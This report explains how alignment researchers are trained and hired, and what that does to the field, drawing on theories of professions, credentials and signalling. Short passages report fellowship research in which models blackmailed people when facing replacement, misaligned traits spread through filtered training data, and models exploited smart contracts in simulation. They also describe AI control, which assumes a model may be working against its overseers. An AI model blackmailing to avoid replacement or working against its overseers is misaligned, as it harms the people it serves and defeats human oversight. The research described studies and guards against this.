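# How training programmes and hiring criteria shape what counts as AI alignment research

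## How do people become alignment researchers, and how did these routes develop?

AI alignment research is technical work meant to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It is part of technical AI safety, the wider field of technical work on preventing harm from AI, which also includes protecting models from theft. Unlike medicine and law, alignment has no licensing board or standard degree. People usually enter the field by taking a short course, sometimes attending a bootcamp, and then completing one or more fellowships, in which they do research under an experienced mentor, usually for several months and usually with pay. They then apply to a fairly small set of AI companies, government institutes and non-profits. Almost all of these courses, bootcamps and fellowships started after 2020.

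### What alignment researchers do

Researchers approach alignment in several ways, and they disagree about which are promising and, in borderline cases, which count as alignment research.

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding the internal parts and computations that produce it. One obstacle is that a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. In a 2023 paper, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues trained a small second network to re-describe a language model's activity as a combination of a few "features" drawn from a large set. These features were easier to interpret than those that other methods found, and the team could identify which of them caused a particular grammatical behaviour. MATS, the largest of the fellowships, highlights the paper on its homepage.

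Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do, especially anything dangerous. To test ability, fellows from MATS and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, collected 405 blockchain contracts (programs that hold and move money) that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025, and had AI models attack them in simulation. Three models found attacks worth $4.6 million in total on the contracts exploited after March 2025, too late to have appeared in the models' training data. To test tendencies, researchers construct a situation and observe how models behave in it. Anthropic describes a fellows' project in which models from several companies resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals.

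Oversight researchers develop methods for supervising and monitoring models whose work people cannot fully check. Those in one branch, AI control, assume that the model may be working against its overseers and look for combinations of monitors, permissions and spot checks that would still work if it were.

Work on training methods changes the model itself. In the best-known technique, people compare pairs of answers, and the model is trained towards the kind they prefer. Researchers also study how training goes wrong. In another project by Anthropic's fellows, a "teacher" model that favoured owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers came to favour owls too. Misaligned behaviour spread in the same way, even after the data was filtered, but only when teacher and student had the same base model.

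Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual work on goals, reasoning and agency, largely without experiments on current models. A typical question is what precisely it would mean for a system to have a goal and keep it while rewriting itself. Approaches to alignment overlap. The Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit in Berkeley, tries to explain neural networks mechanistically, as interpretability researchers do, but it works through theory and asks its trainees for a strong mathematical background.

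All four of the experimental projects above came out of fellowships. Trainees do a good deal of the field's visible research, so a programme's choice of projects directly affects what gets studied.

### From forums to fellowships

In the 2000s there were almost no jobs in alignment research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and modern alignment research grew from his work, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer. People discovered the subject by reading Yudkowsky's essays, the forum LessWrong (from 2009), and a very long Harry Potter fan fiction that many of today's prominent researchers credit with drawing them in. Newcomers posted arguments for others to criticise in public. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the topic some academic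 standing with a 2003 paper that popularised the thought experiment of an AI that turns everything into paperclips.

A few more places to do paid alignment work appeared in the 2010s. DeepMind opened in 2010 and OpenAI at the end of 2015, and both let some staff work on alignment. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. To enter the field in this period, people had to find one of a handful of sympathetic doctoral supervisors or get hired onto a small company team. Most academics avoided the subject; David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that they dismissed it as "very fringe". AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018 and puts volunteers into project teams, was an early attempt to give outsiders a way into the field.

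The present system dates from about 2021. That year a reading course called AI Safety Fundamentals, now run by the non-profit BlueDot Impact, began taking groups of beginners through a fixed syllabus. Redwood Research, a non-profit founded in 2021, ran a machine-learning bootcamp called MLAB in the winter of 2021–22 because it believed that people who wanted to do alignment work needed to be able to build models and take them apart. ARENA, a London bootcamp, adopted MLAB's format and much of its material about a year later.

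MATS came directly out of the reading course. Ryan Kidd, its co-executive director, described its beginnings in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution from around January 2026. (MATS sponsors the podcast, though the host said the episode was not part of the deal.) The pilot in late 2021 had no open applications. Its five participants, including Kidd, were all nominated from the first AI Safety Fundamentals course. Of the two founders, Victor Warlop left soon afterwards and Oliver Zhang left to co-found the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit. By summer 2026 the programme was placing about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, according to *Stream–applicant matching*, an internal MATS analysis. Its initials used to stand for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars and now stand for Machine Alignment, Transparency &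 Security. The new name describes a wider programme, though a name is weak evidence and the fellowship still has a theory track.

Some fellows went on to found organisations that employ other researchers. Marius Hobbhahn, who took part in MATS in the winter of 2022–23, now heads Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour. He says Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS" because the founders got to know one another's work there. Timaeus, an interpretability group, has a similar origin.

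Companies and governments then created their own routes into the field. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, in 2023, which gave evaluators a public employer. Anthropic announced its Fellows Program at the end of 2024, and OpenAI announced a Safety Fellowship in April 2026. The newest schemes recruit more senior people. The Anthropic Residency, whose first round of applications closed on November 22, 2026, offers professors, founders and senior engineers placements of six weeks to six months. It pays at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year and doesn't require a background in machine learning.

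Meanwhile, some of the older routes closed. In 2024, Bostrom's institute at Oxford shut and MIRI moved from technical research to advocacy. MIRI, the institute behind Yudkowsky's essays, now campaigns for international limits on AI, so someone who comes to the subject through those essays today would have to look elsewhere for a research post.

### How many people do it

Stephen McAleese has estimated the size of the field twice, first in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) and again in September 2025. The first estimate was about 300 full-time technical researchers. The second was about 600, plus about 500 people working on policy, governance and advocacy. For the 2025 estimate, McAleese listed every organisation that turned up in web searches and in an AI research tool, then estimated each one's staff from its website. The technical list had 70 organisations,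 and those still active had 620 people.

These numbers are rough, and include both undercounts and overcounts. They cover organisations that call their work AI safety, so they leave out university researchers who do the same work under another label, and they include few Chinese groups. A member of CHAI put the centre's technical staff at about 18, while McAleese had entered 10. Other errors make the count too high. The 2025 list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. It also includes training programmes, such as MATS with 20 people, so some of the people counted as researchers run courses instead. A commenter on the 2022 estimate thought its figure for non-technical staff should be nearer 55 than 100.

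The growth rate is only slightly more reliable than the headcount. A curve fitted to the years from 2010 gives growth of 21% a year, and a doubling between 2022 and 2025 implies 26%. The dataset has a single staff figure for each organisation and applies it to every year since the organisation was founded, which overstates early headcounts and understates growth. There seems to be no comparable count for 2026. Another year of growth at these rates would bring the technical total to between 750 and 780.

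Applications have grown much faster than jobs. Kidd put the field's growth at about 25% a year and the growth in MATS applications at 40% to 70%. Transformer reported that those applications rose roughly twentyfold over three years, which is inconsistent with Kidd's range, since even 70% a year compounds to less than fivefold. The larger figure may start from one of the tiny early cohorts. Even if applications grew by 50% a year, within Kidd's range, and jobs by 25%, the number of applicants per job would rise by about 70% in three years.

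### The usual path today

*Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a guide posted on LessWrong in May 2026, describes the route as a series of levels. The first is BlueDot's introductory courses, which take five or six days each and are easy to get into. The next is technical training, especially ARENA, a month-long bootcamp with exercises on the basics of deep learning, language model architecture and mechanistic interpretability. Many mentors assume that applicants know this material, whether they learned it at the bootcamp or on their own from the public files.

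The third level is part-time online fellowships, which are unpaid and can be combined with a job. SPAR is the largest and the default starting point. The aim is a first solid result, ideally a paper at a major machine-learning conference, which may take several attempts, according to the guide. The top level is full-time paid fellowships. By the guide's anecdotal estimate, the typical person admitted to one already has a first-author paper at a leading conference or something equivalent. The whole transition usually takes a year or more, but can take several months if things go well.

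*AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) is a running list of the programmes and their terms. Pivotal Research, which runs a smaller fellowship, publishes its acceptance rate, and *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) gives the pay for Anthropic's fellowship.

| Programme | Length and place | Pay | Intake | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | courses of 5–6 days | none | easy to enter | *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* |
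| ARENA | 4–5 weeks, London | costs covered | ninth round ended November 2026 | Larkin |
| SPAR | part-time, online | none | over 200 people; about 20% of applicants | *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* |
| MATS | 10–12 weeks, Berkeley and London | $1,250 a week, plus housing and meals | about 120 a cohort; 4–7% of applicants | MATS; The Cognitive Revolution |
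| LASR Labs | 13 weeks, London | £15,000 | small teams, winter and summer rounds | Larkin |
| ERA | 10 weeks, Cambridge | stipend and expenses | any career stage | Larkin |
| Astra | 5 months, Berkeley | $8,400 a month | no AI safety experience needed | Larkin |
| Pivotal | research fellowship | not listed | 129 alumni in seven cohorts; about 3% of applicants | Pivotal Research |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week | 32 from over 2,000 applications in autumn 2025 | Rumage; *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* |

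The acceptance rates are easy to misread. In one recent round, MATS took 4% or 5% of the people who filled in its first form, but 6.5% to 7% of those who completed an application to particular mentors. SPAR's 20% is the rate for people who apply to three to five projects at once. Rates near 5% also do not mean that 95% of applicants get no place anywhere, because the same people apply to several programmes. Rejection is still common enough that *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a 2026 post, supplies template letters that steer unsuccessful candidates towards other ways of learning.

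MATS responded in 2026 by moving to three fellowships a year and adding tracks in biosecurity and in founding organisations. If every cohort reached 120 fellows, it would offer 360 places a year, about half the number of technical researchers McAleese projects. About three-quarters of fellows continue into a funded extension of six to twelve months, so many spend most of a year in the programme.

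It is less clear how many people climb the levels in order. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni, found 13 people who had moved directly between MATS and SPAR, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA. The author calls these links very strong, but they involve few of the alumni. People also don't always move upwards. One person in ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* has a doctorate and had already finished both LASR and MATS. Because jobs are growing more slowly than applications, a fellowship can be a way to keep working while looking for a post, and some people do two or three.

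Experienced machine-learning researchers can also apply directly for jobs, as the LessWrong guide advises, and some students enter the field through a doctorate. Fellowships for doctoral students can be competitive too. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* names 14 winners from 240 applications, a rate of about 6%, which is close to that of MATS.

Information about what participants do afterwards comes mainly from the programmes themselves. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni work in "AI alignment, transparency, and security", which is a broad description, and Kidd added that some of them are independent researchers living on grants. Anthropic advertised that over 40% of its fellows received a full-time offer, and a later advertisement gave the figure as 25–50%, depending on the cohort. Either rate would be high for a four-month programme, but these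 figures don't measure how many of the fellows would have found such a job without it.

### Who pays for the training

Most participants pay nothing. Algoverse is a partial exception. It charges tuition for its general AI research programme but uses philanthropic money to run a free AI safety fellowship.

Much of the money comes from donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good and that took up the risks of advanced AI early. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to an article in Transformer, which gets most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving, the organisation has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on what it calls "navigating transformative AI". The same article describes the backers of MATS and ARENA as a close-knit group. Coefficient Giving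 also supports BlueDot Impact and Constellation, the Berkeley research centre that runs the Astra fellowship. Companies pay for their own schemes, and taxpayers fund the government institutes.

The people who select candidates also overlap. Kidd said that MATS chooses its mentors by surveying 20 to 40 senior researchers and heads of organisations, and that it reserves some places for variety. Many of those mentors work at the companies and non-profits that later hire the fellows. Anthropic's mentors share an application, and MATS tells candidates that people from that group often end up at Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI. Constellation runs Astra and also handles applications and interviews for Anthropic's fellowship.

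By August 2026 more than 527 people had been through MATS. If 80% of them work in the field, that is about 420 people. McAleese's 2025 count of the field was 1,100, technical and non-technical together. Even if the true number were twice as high, MATS, which began with five people from a reading group, would have trained nearly a fifth of the field. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, published in December 2026, Garg treats each project on a fellowship's list as a bet on where the next researchers should go. A few organisations now choose most of these projects, and they or their close colleagues then do much of the hiring. By deciding who is competent to do alignment research, these programmes and employers may also be deciding what counts as alignment research.

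## How can training and hiring define a field's work?

Sociologists have studied for decades how an occupation gains control over a kind of work, and economists have studied what an employer can learn from a certificate. Most of their cases are doctors, lawyers, librarians and ordinary job applicants. Alignment research has no licence, no accrediting body and no legal monopoly, so parts of these theories don't apply to it.

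Alignment research is hardly a profession by one common definition. Muzio, Aulakh and Kirkpatrick, in *Professional Occupations and Organizations*, use "professionalism" for a labour market in which the members of an occupation, rather than its customers or employers, decide what the work consists of and who does it well. They also list seven stages through which, according to the sociologist Harold Wilensky, occupations historically became professions: full-time work, a training school, a university course, a local association, a national association, a state licence and a code of ethics. Alignment researchers have full-time jobs, and bootcamps and fellowships in place of the training school, but no association that could expel a member. Control over the work is also split, since companies and donors decide what to fund while senior researchers choose many of the projects and most of the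 trainees.

Muzio and colleagues describe two opposing views of barriers to entry. Functionalists hold that strict entry requirements protect the public from incompetent practitioners, while later writers, who focus on power, hold that they protect the incomes and status of existing practitioners. Selective admission is consistent with both views, so a fellowship's 5% acceptance rate is not evidence for either. Knowing whether admitted applicants go on to do better research than rejected ones would help.

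### Jurisdiction: who gets to name the problem

Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) examines competition between professions, whereas earlier sociologists mostly studied one profession at a time. Professions compete for jurisdiction, a recognised claim to a kind of work, and they win or lose it through how their members handle individual cases. Practitioners diagnose a case by classifying it as a type of problem their profession recognises, and treat it by prescribing a response. When the diagnosis doesn't make the right treatment obvious, they use inference to connect the two. Diagnosis, treatment and inference all rest on abstract academic knowledge, which lets members recognise unfamiliar problems as their own.

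In one experiment, models from several companies resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. An alignment researcher might diagnose a goal that the model picked up in training, infer that a few corrective examples won't remove it, and prescribe a different training method or a monitor. A security engineer might diagnose excessive permissions and remove the model's access to email. A lawyer might say the problem is that nobody is liable for the damage. All three could be right, but the company gives staff and budget to the group whose diagnosis it accepts.

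Abbott's theory therefore predicts that alignment courses will teach a shared set of problem types with methods attached, and that graduates will sort new problems into those types even where an outsider's approach would work as well. It also predicts expansion, because Abbott distinguishes professions from other occupations that compete for work by their use of abstract knowledge to take over new areas. The biosecurity track that MATS added in 2026 slightly resembles this, although one fellowship adding a track is far less than a profession taking over a field.

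In Abbott's theory, professions claim jurisdiction over work in law, before the public and in the workplace. The legal part doesn't apply to alignment research, because anyone may call themselves an alignment researcher and no company has to consult one before it releases a model. The workplace part applies well, because a small number of employers decide which team handles which problem. Employers can also change those decisions, so any jurisdiction that alignment researchers hold is less secure than a doctor's.

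*The system of professions*, a review of Abbott's book of the same name, describes how cataloguing was once an esoteric skill but passed to clerical staff after librarians wrote down its rules. Something similar could happen to evaluations. Once a team has published a set of tests with instructions for running them, ordinary software staff can take over, and researchers who want to keep their standing have a reason to move on to work that is harder to write down. The review also points out a serious limit of Abbott's theory, which has many variables and no formula for weighing them, so a reader can predict where groups will dispute a jurisdiction but not who will win it.

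### Closure and boundary-work

Sociologists say a group has achieved closure when it wins exclusive access to some kind of work. The textbook chapter *Boundary work and social closure* points out that healthcare was an open field for much of human history, until medicine and neighbouring professions divided it into separate scopes of practice, which now determine what students learn.

Magali Sarfatti Larson, in *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977), explained why closure usually involves standard training. Buyers can't inspect an expert's service beforehand, so to make them trust it, experts put everyone who provides the service through similar schooling. This requires agreement on what to teach, so experts who want a reliable market have a motive to settle, or at least hide, their disputes about basic questions. Randall Collins was more sceptical in *The Credential Society* (1979). He argued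 that American employers had raised educational requirements faster than jobs became more difficult, and that people learned most of their skills at work. Some groups used degrees like a currency to keep good jobs for people like themselves, and degrees lost value as more people acquired them.

Larson's argument only partly fits alignment. The buyers are often experts themselves, such as a research lead at an AI company who can read an applicant's code and papers. Donors and government officials may be less able to judge research, but they can use a well-known fellowship as a sign of quality. Closure can also only be partial, because experienced researchers can apply for jobs without a fellowship and are at worst disadvantaged by not having one.

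Collins's credential inflation seems to fit better, since people who already have a paper at a leading conference now apply for what are nominally training places. But the standard of the people admitted also rises when applications grow faster than posts, whatever employers believe about credentials. Evidence for Collins would have to show that requirements rose while the work stayed equally difficult, and the work of studying AI models has itself changed a great deal since 2021.

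Closure concerns who can enter a field. In 1983, Thomas Gieryn described a related activity, drawing lines around what counts as science, which he named boundary-work. One of his cases was John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who campaigned for public support of science. Tyndall described science as practical and tested by experiment when his rivals were clergymen, but as theoretical and valuable apart from any use when they were engineers. Gieryn concluded that scientists draw the boundary where it helps them gain authority, exclude a rival or keep outsiders from interfering, and that no single essence of science underlies all their descriptions.

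This theory doesn't require a field to have a licence or legal monopoly, so all of it applies to alignment research. If it is right, we would expect alignment researchers to describe their field differently to different neighbouring groups. They would stress the purpose of their work to engineers who make models more capable, and its experiments and measurement to philosophers and critics of the technology industry.

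*Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) examines what people accept as legitimate work in AI ethics, a neighbouring field. It draws on 75 interviews with technologists, including researchers, open-source contributors, artists and activists. Practices that relied on scholarly authority, automation or numbers had gained some legitimacy, while those based on people's lived experience had not. Because the interviews concern ethics, they can't establish that alignment researchers rank work the same way, but they make it plausible that technical employers take quantified work more seriously. That would matter to anyone choosing a project with a job application in mind.

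### Why organisations become alike

In the late 1970s, Walter Powell, a sociologist who had just begun teaching management at Yale, noticed colourfully dressed students hurrying into the bathrooms before job interviews and coming out in muted business clothes, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*. He and a colleague, Paul DiMaggio, wanted to know what makes whole organisations similar in this way. In *The iron cage revisited*, a reprint of their 1983 article, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) argued that once organisations form a recognisable field, people who sensibly try to change them make them more alike.

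In "The Iron Cage Revisited" (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three pressures that make organisations in a field more alike. Coercive pressure comes from bodies that organisations depend on, such as governments and funders. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, because managers who don't know what works copy organisations that appear successful. Normative pressure, the most relevant to fellowships, comes from the professions. People who had the same training and belong to the same networks tend to see problems in the same way. Employers then recruit from the same few programmes and promote by similar criteria, until the people in charge of different organisations are nearly interchangeable.

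People who cite the theory often leave out its conditions, which Powell (2023) summarises in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a lecture on the article's history. Where competition is fierce and rewards performance, competition alone makes organisations in the same niche grow alike. Without such competition, they may still grow alike if they belong to a well-structured field and at least one further condition holds: they share formal or informal regulation, success is ambiguous or unpredictable, or there is an active attempt to professionalise or certify the work.

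Alignment non-profits meet these conditions fairly well. A group whose research agenda is mistaken faces no market penalty. Success is highly ambiguous, since nobody can yet demonstrate that a method would keep a much more capable model safe. The field is small and its members know one another. Many of the groups share a large donor, Coefficient Giving, which might act as an informal regulator even if its staff never ask for any particular project. AI companies differ because they compete fiercely for customers. Pressure to make their products reliable could push their alignment teams towards similar work even without fellowships.

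The theory predicts that alignment organisations will be similar, but a common funder, imitation or shared training would each be enough to make them so. Finding that they are alike would therefore not show which of these was responsible.

Powell also conceded in the lecture that "coercive" pressure sounds much like the older idea that organisations obey whoever supplies their resources. The article did not explain what happens when the mechanisms work against each other, for instance when two groups of professionals clash, and it overlooked fields such as science in which innovation is itself an institution. Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, argues more broadly that three decades of research on growing similarity had been one-sided and had neglected the ways in which institutions diverge. The point about science applies to alignment research, where a fellow who repeats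 last year's paper gets little credit for it. Alignment groups are thus likely to resemble each other more in their methods and the kinds of question they ask than in their exact topics.

### What a signal tells an employer

Sociologists treat credentials mainly as tools that groups use, while economists usually start with an employer who lacks information. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered an employer who can't observe how productive applicants are and may take some time to find out after hiring them. Applicants can acquire a signal that the employer sees, such as a degree. The signal separates strong applicants from weak ones only if strong applicants need less time, effort or money to acquire it. Otherwise everyone would find it equally worthwhile, and the employer would learn nothing from it.

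In Spence's example, weaker workers have a productivity of 1 and stronger workers a productivity of 2. A signal of level *y* costs a weaker worker *y* and a stronger worker *y*/2. The employer believes that anyone with a signal of at least *y\** is strong and pays them 2, and pays everyone else 1. Since pay rises only at *y\**, each worker picks either 0 or *y\**.

- A weaker worker gets 1 without the signal and 2 − *y\** with it, and so does without it if *y\** is greater than 1.
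- A stronger worker gets 1 without the signal and 2 − *y\**/2 with it, and so acquires it if *y\** is less than 2.

Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly. With *y\** at 1.5, a weaker worker who acquired the signal would be left with 0.5, and a stronger one with 1.25. The employer then sees that all workers with the signal produce 2 and all those without it produce 1, which confirms the employer's belief and keeps the requirement in place.

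In this example, nobody learns anything useful by acquiring the signal. Its content can be arbitrary, provided that stronger workers find it easier. Raising the requirement *y\** from 1.1 to 1.9 leaves the sorting unchanged and costs each stronger worker another 0.4. The signal can also leave all workers worse off. If half the workers are weak and there is no signal, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. With the signal, weaker workers get 1, and stronger workers keep less than 1.5 after paying for it. Stronger workers can be better off with the signal if they are a minority and the requirement is not too high.

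Spence also showed that everyone can end up acquiring the signal, in which case it conveys no information. Suppose half the workers are weak, and the employer assumes that anyone without the signal is weak and that half of those with it are. The wage is then 1.5 with the signal and 1 without it. If *y\** is below 0.5, even weaker workers find the signal worth acquiring. No one then applies without it, so the employer never meets a strong applicant who lacks it and never discovers that the assumption about such applicants is wrong. Familiarity with ARENA's exercises could end up like this. If almost every applicant has done them, they no longer distinguish anyone, but leaving them out still looks bad.

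Untested beliefs can also keep particular kinds of people out. An employer who expects little from a group may never hire from it and so never learn otherwise. Spence showed that two groups with the same mix of abilities can face different education requirements indefinitely, for example a level of 1.1 for men and 1.9 for women, because the employer judges each group by its own record. A person's past can work the same way as their sex, since applicants can't change it either. An able philosopher could therefore need much stronger evidence of ability than an equally able programmer, without any employer seeing data that contradict the practice.

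Alignment hiring differs from Spence's model in two ways. Anyone in Spence's example can acquire the signal by putting in the money and effort it requires, while a fellowship rejects most applicants. A completed fellowship therefore also shows that an admissions committee chose the person, and the model better describes what people do beforehand, when they write papers and take on part-time projects to be considered at all. Employers also get weaker feedback. Spence's employer eventually learns what each worker produces, but an employer of alignment researchers may wait years to learn whether a line of research was any good. In the meantime it may judge staff by their papers, which is often how it chose them, so it could go on believing in a poor signal for longer than an employer in Spence's model could.

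The most important difference concerns ability, which Spence's main example treats as a single quantity. Spence noted in passing that a signal may work for one type of job and fail for another, because the people who acquire it easily are good at one thing and not necessarily at the other. A fast programmer can easily build a working experiment in three weeks, but this may be hard for someone whose strength is spotting that the field has posed a question badly. Arbitrary signal content only wastes effort in the simple example, but when there are several kinds of ability, the content also determines which kind gets hired.

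### Training that does add skill

Economists who treat education as human capital, or skill acquired by investing time and money, assume instead that training raises earnings because it makes people better at their jobs. The two accounts are compatible. In the models in *Signaling, Screening, and Information*, a worker's output depends on the worker's type, the job and the amount of education. *Job market signaling with human capital investment* (Lee and Yoo, 2013) changes Spence's model so that a worker has to acquire skill to make the signal easier to acquire. Spence also allowed that education might be productive, but added that if it were productive enough for everyone to take it, it might stop working as a signal.

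The two accounts imply different effects on a person's later research. If a fellowship mainly adds skill, someone who attends should do better research afterwards than an equally able person who was offered a place and turned it down. If it mainly signals ability, the two should do equally good research, though the one who attended will probably find a job sooner. Job-placement rates can't show which account is right, since they should be high under both. The human-capital account is most plausible for bootcamps, where people learn to build a language model and inspect its parts, and go on to use those skills in interpretability and much other experimental work.

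A programme that teaches real skills can still narrow a field. People get better at what the programme teaches, so continuing with it is easier than starting something else, and employers who want results soon have good reason to hire them for that work. This narrowing can occur even if fellowships provide excellent training, and explaining it doesn't require signalling theory.

### Effort goes where the measurements are

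Once admitted to a programme, applicants also decide how to divide their time. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this kind of choice in 1991, in a model of a worker who has several tasks and an employer who can measure some of them better than others. Rewarding a measured task makes the worker try harder at it. It also discourages spending time on other tasks, because the worker gives up some of the reward by doing so. In their best-known example, teachers who are paid according to their pupils' test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't cover.

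A fellow might have twelve weeks to divide between running an experiment and rethinking the question behind it, with a week of either equally tiring. If mentors and employers give credit for the experiment but can't see the rethinking, even a little credit will lead the fellow to spend all twelve weeks on the experiment. A fellow who enjoys the rethinking for its own sake will keep some time for it, but less as the credit grows.

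Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an employer needs two tasks done and can measure only one, the best policy may be a fixed wage with no reward for results. They also suggested grouping tasks into jobs by how easy they are to measure, so that one person does the measurable work and another, on a fixed wage, does the rest. In alignment, this reasoning supports long, secure posts for people who work on badly defined questions, which is nearly the opposite of a three-month fellowship followed by a competitive application.

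The model fits well but not completely. Fellows receive a flat stipend, so their incentive is the prospect of the next job, and the model applies only to the extent that employers reward papers and finished experiments over other evidence. Mentors can sometimes see good thinking that produced no paper, and they can describe it in a reference. The model's prediction also conflicts with the one from librarianship. Abbott's theory suggests that established researchers will abandon work once others can do it from written instructions, whereas this model predicts that newcomers will crowd into work that others can easily check. Both could be true at different stages of a career, in which case the newest researchers would have the least freedom to choose an unusual question.

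### A study of the field's own culture

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published one of the few academic studies of the AI safety field, *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, in the journal First Monday in April 2024. They asked how people in AI safety build and maintain an epistemic culture, which is a group's shared way of producing knowledge and deciding what to believe. They examined this culture at four "sites": online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

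Ahmed and colleagues concluded that several overlapping communities had merged into one. Its members drew on effective altruism, the study of risks to human survival, and longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in present decisions. The community's recruitment and research supported each other. Ahmed and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job building language models at a technology company, and spends evenings on safety papers that the same forums recommend. By then, the student's ideas about what matters in AI and who is worth reading have come from a single source. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried also paid for a large expansion of the community through the FTX Future Fund. The fund collapsed within the year but the community carried on, which suggests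 that it did not depend on that one donor.

The study supports the idea that training and belief are linked in this field, and it explains how in much more detail than the general theories do. It offers little evidence on whether training changes what people research, because it doesn't compare people who went through the community's programmes with similar people who didn't. Its four sites show how the community presents and reproduces itself. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left out parallel communities, so a reader can't tell whether AI safety is more tightly knit than AI ethics, for example, or any other young field whose members all know one another. Forums and prizes were also more open to outsiders than most university departments, which weakens the study as evidence that the field is closed.

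The study appeared in a special issue with an openly critical purpose. The issue's introduction, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, describes mainstream computer science as constrained by the wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists. That purpose probably influenced which features of the community seemed worth describing, though it doesn't make the study's observations wrong. Princeton CITP, the university's centre for information technology policy, had earlier announced a talk on the study as work in progress, together with a second project on the working practices of people in alignment. The second project is more relevant to how training affects daily research.

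### Defining the field by its aim or by its usual topics

Whether a field has narrowed depends on where one draws its boundaries. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) compare several ways of drawing them. They begin with a simple definition, that a project belongs to AI safety if it is meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Many researchers would accept this definition if asked, but the two philosophers argue that people in the field often apply a narrower one in practice. Some treat AI safety as being about catastrophes caused by future systems. The Alignment Forum, where much of the field's discussion takes place, gives the danger from misaligned powerful AI as the main reason it exists. Others treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which means that work has to use engineering methods to count.

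The definitions disagree about particular projects. The table below applies them to examples based on those that Harding and Kirk-Giannini discuss.

| Project | Any harm from AI | Catastrophic harm from future AI | Engineering methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring bias in a model now in use | in | out | depends on method |
| Making current models robust to hostile inputs | in | in only with an argument about future systems | in |
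| Philosophical work on whether capable agents would seek power | in | in | out |
| Licensing models by the computing power used to train them | in | in if aimed at catastrophe | out |
| Asking what makes an AI system's power over people legitimate | out | out | out |

Alignment research, the narrower field, has the same difficulty, because defining it by its aim includes different work than defining it by its usual topics. A study of how nurses' instructions to a medical model differ from what they want fits the aim but none of the usual topics. An interpretability paper on a network that predicts protein shapes fits a usual topic, but it may have nothing to do with anyone's intentions. A count by topic would include the protein paper and leave out the nursing study.

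Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour the definition by aim because they think it better explains what existing work has in common. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text its developers trained it on, so a boundary between "social" and "catastrophic" harm splits a single technical problem. They also think this definition would lead to less harm, because funders would judge each project by how much harm it is likely to prevent. They answer the objection that work on catastrophes would lose out by saying that it would lose only its automatic priority and could still win on merit. They suspect that it often wouldn't, but offer no estimate.

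They also describe a form of gatekeeping that is directly relevant to admissions. Two teams could run much the same experiments on a current model, and one of them could add a paragraph explaining why the results should hold for more powerful systems. Under the catastrophic definition, only that team has done AI safety research. The researchers who think to add the paragraph mostly already accept the field's outlook. An applicant from a reading group would know to write it, but an equally good applicant from an ordinary machine-learning laboratory might not.

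The practical half of their case is weaker than it looks, because it depends on ranking projects accurately by the harm they would prevent. A community that did this would prevent more harm than one that ranked projects by something else, but nobody can do it well, least of all the staff of a programme with two thousand applications and a few dozen places. They have to go by topic, method and phrasing, and applicants soon learn which ones to show them.

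## What do the courses and final projects teach as alignment work?

Courses teach many applicants the topics and methods that selection committees look for. The courses publish their syllabuses, so readers can compare how much time each gives to different approaches. ARENA, the London bootcamp, deserves the closest reading because other courses reuse its exercises and many fellowship mentors assume that applicants know its material.

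### ARENA's five weeks

ARENA's ninth round ran from October 5 to November 6, 2026. It planned to spend one week on each chapter and have participants program in pairs for most of the early days.

The first week, on neural network fundamentals, is optional. In the second week, participants build a copy of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and learn to study how it works inside. They use probes, simple classifiers that detect a property from a model's internal activity, and steering vectors, which are added to that activity to change the model's behaviour. The third week covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Participants write the standard algorithms and apply them to language models, with rewards based on human preferences or automatic checks of the model's answers.

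In the fourth week, participants write a multiple-choice test for models and run it with Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. They also build agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps, and can try some methods from AI control. They spend the fifth week on a capstone, a short research project of their own.

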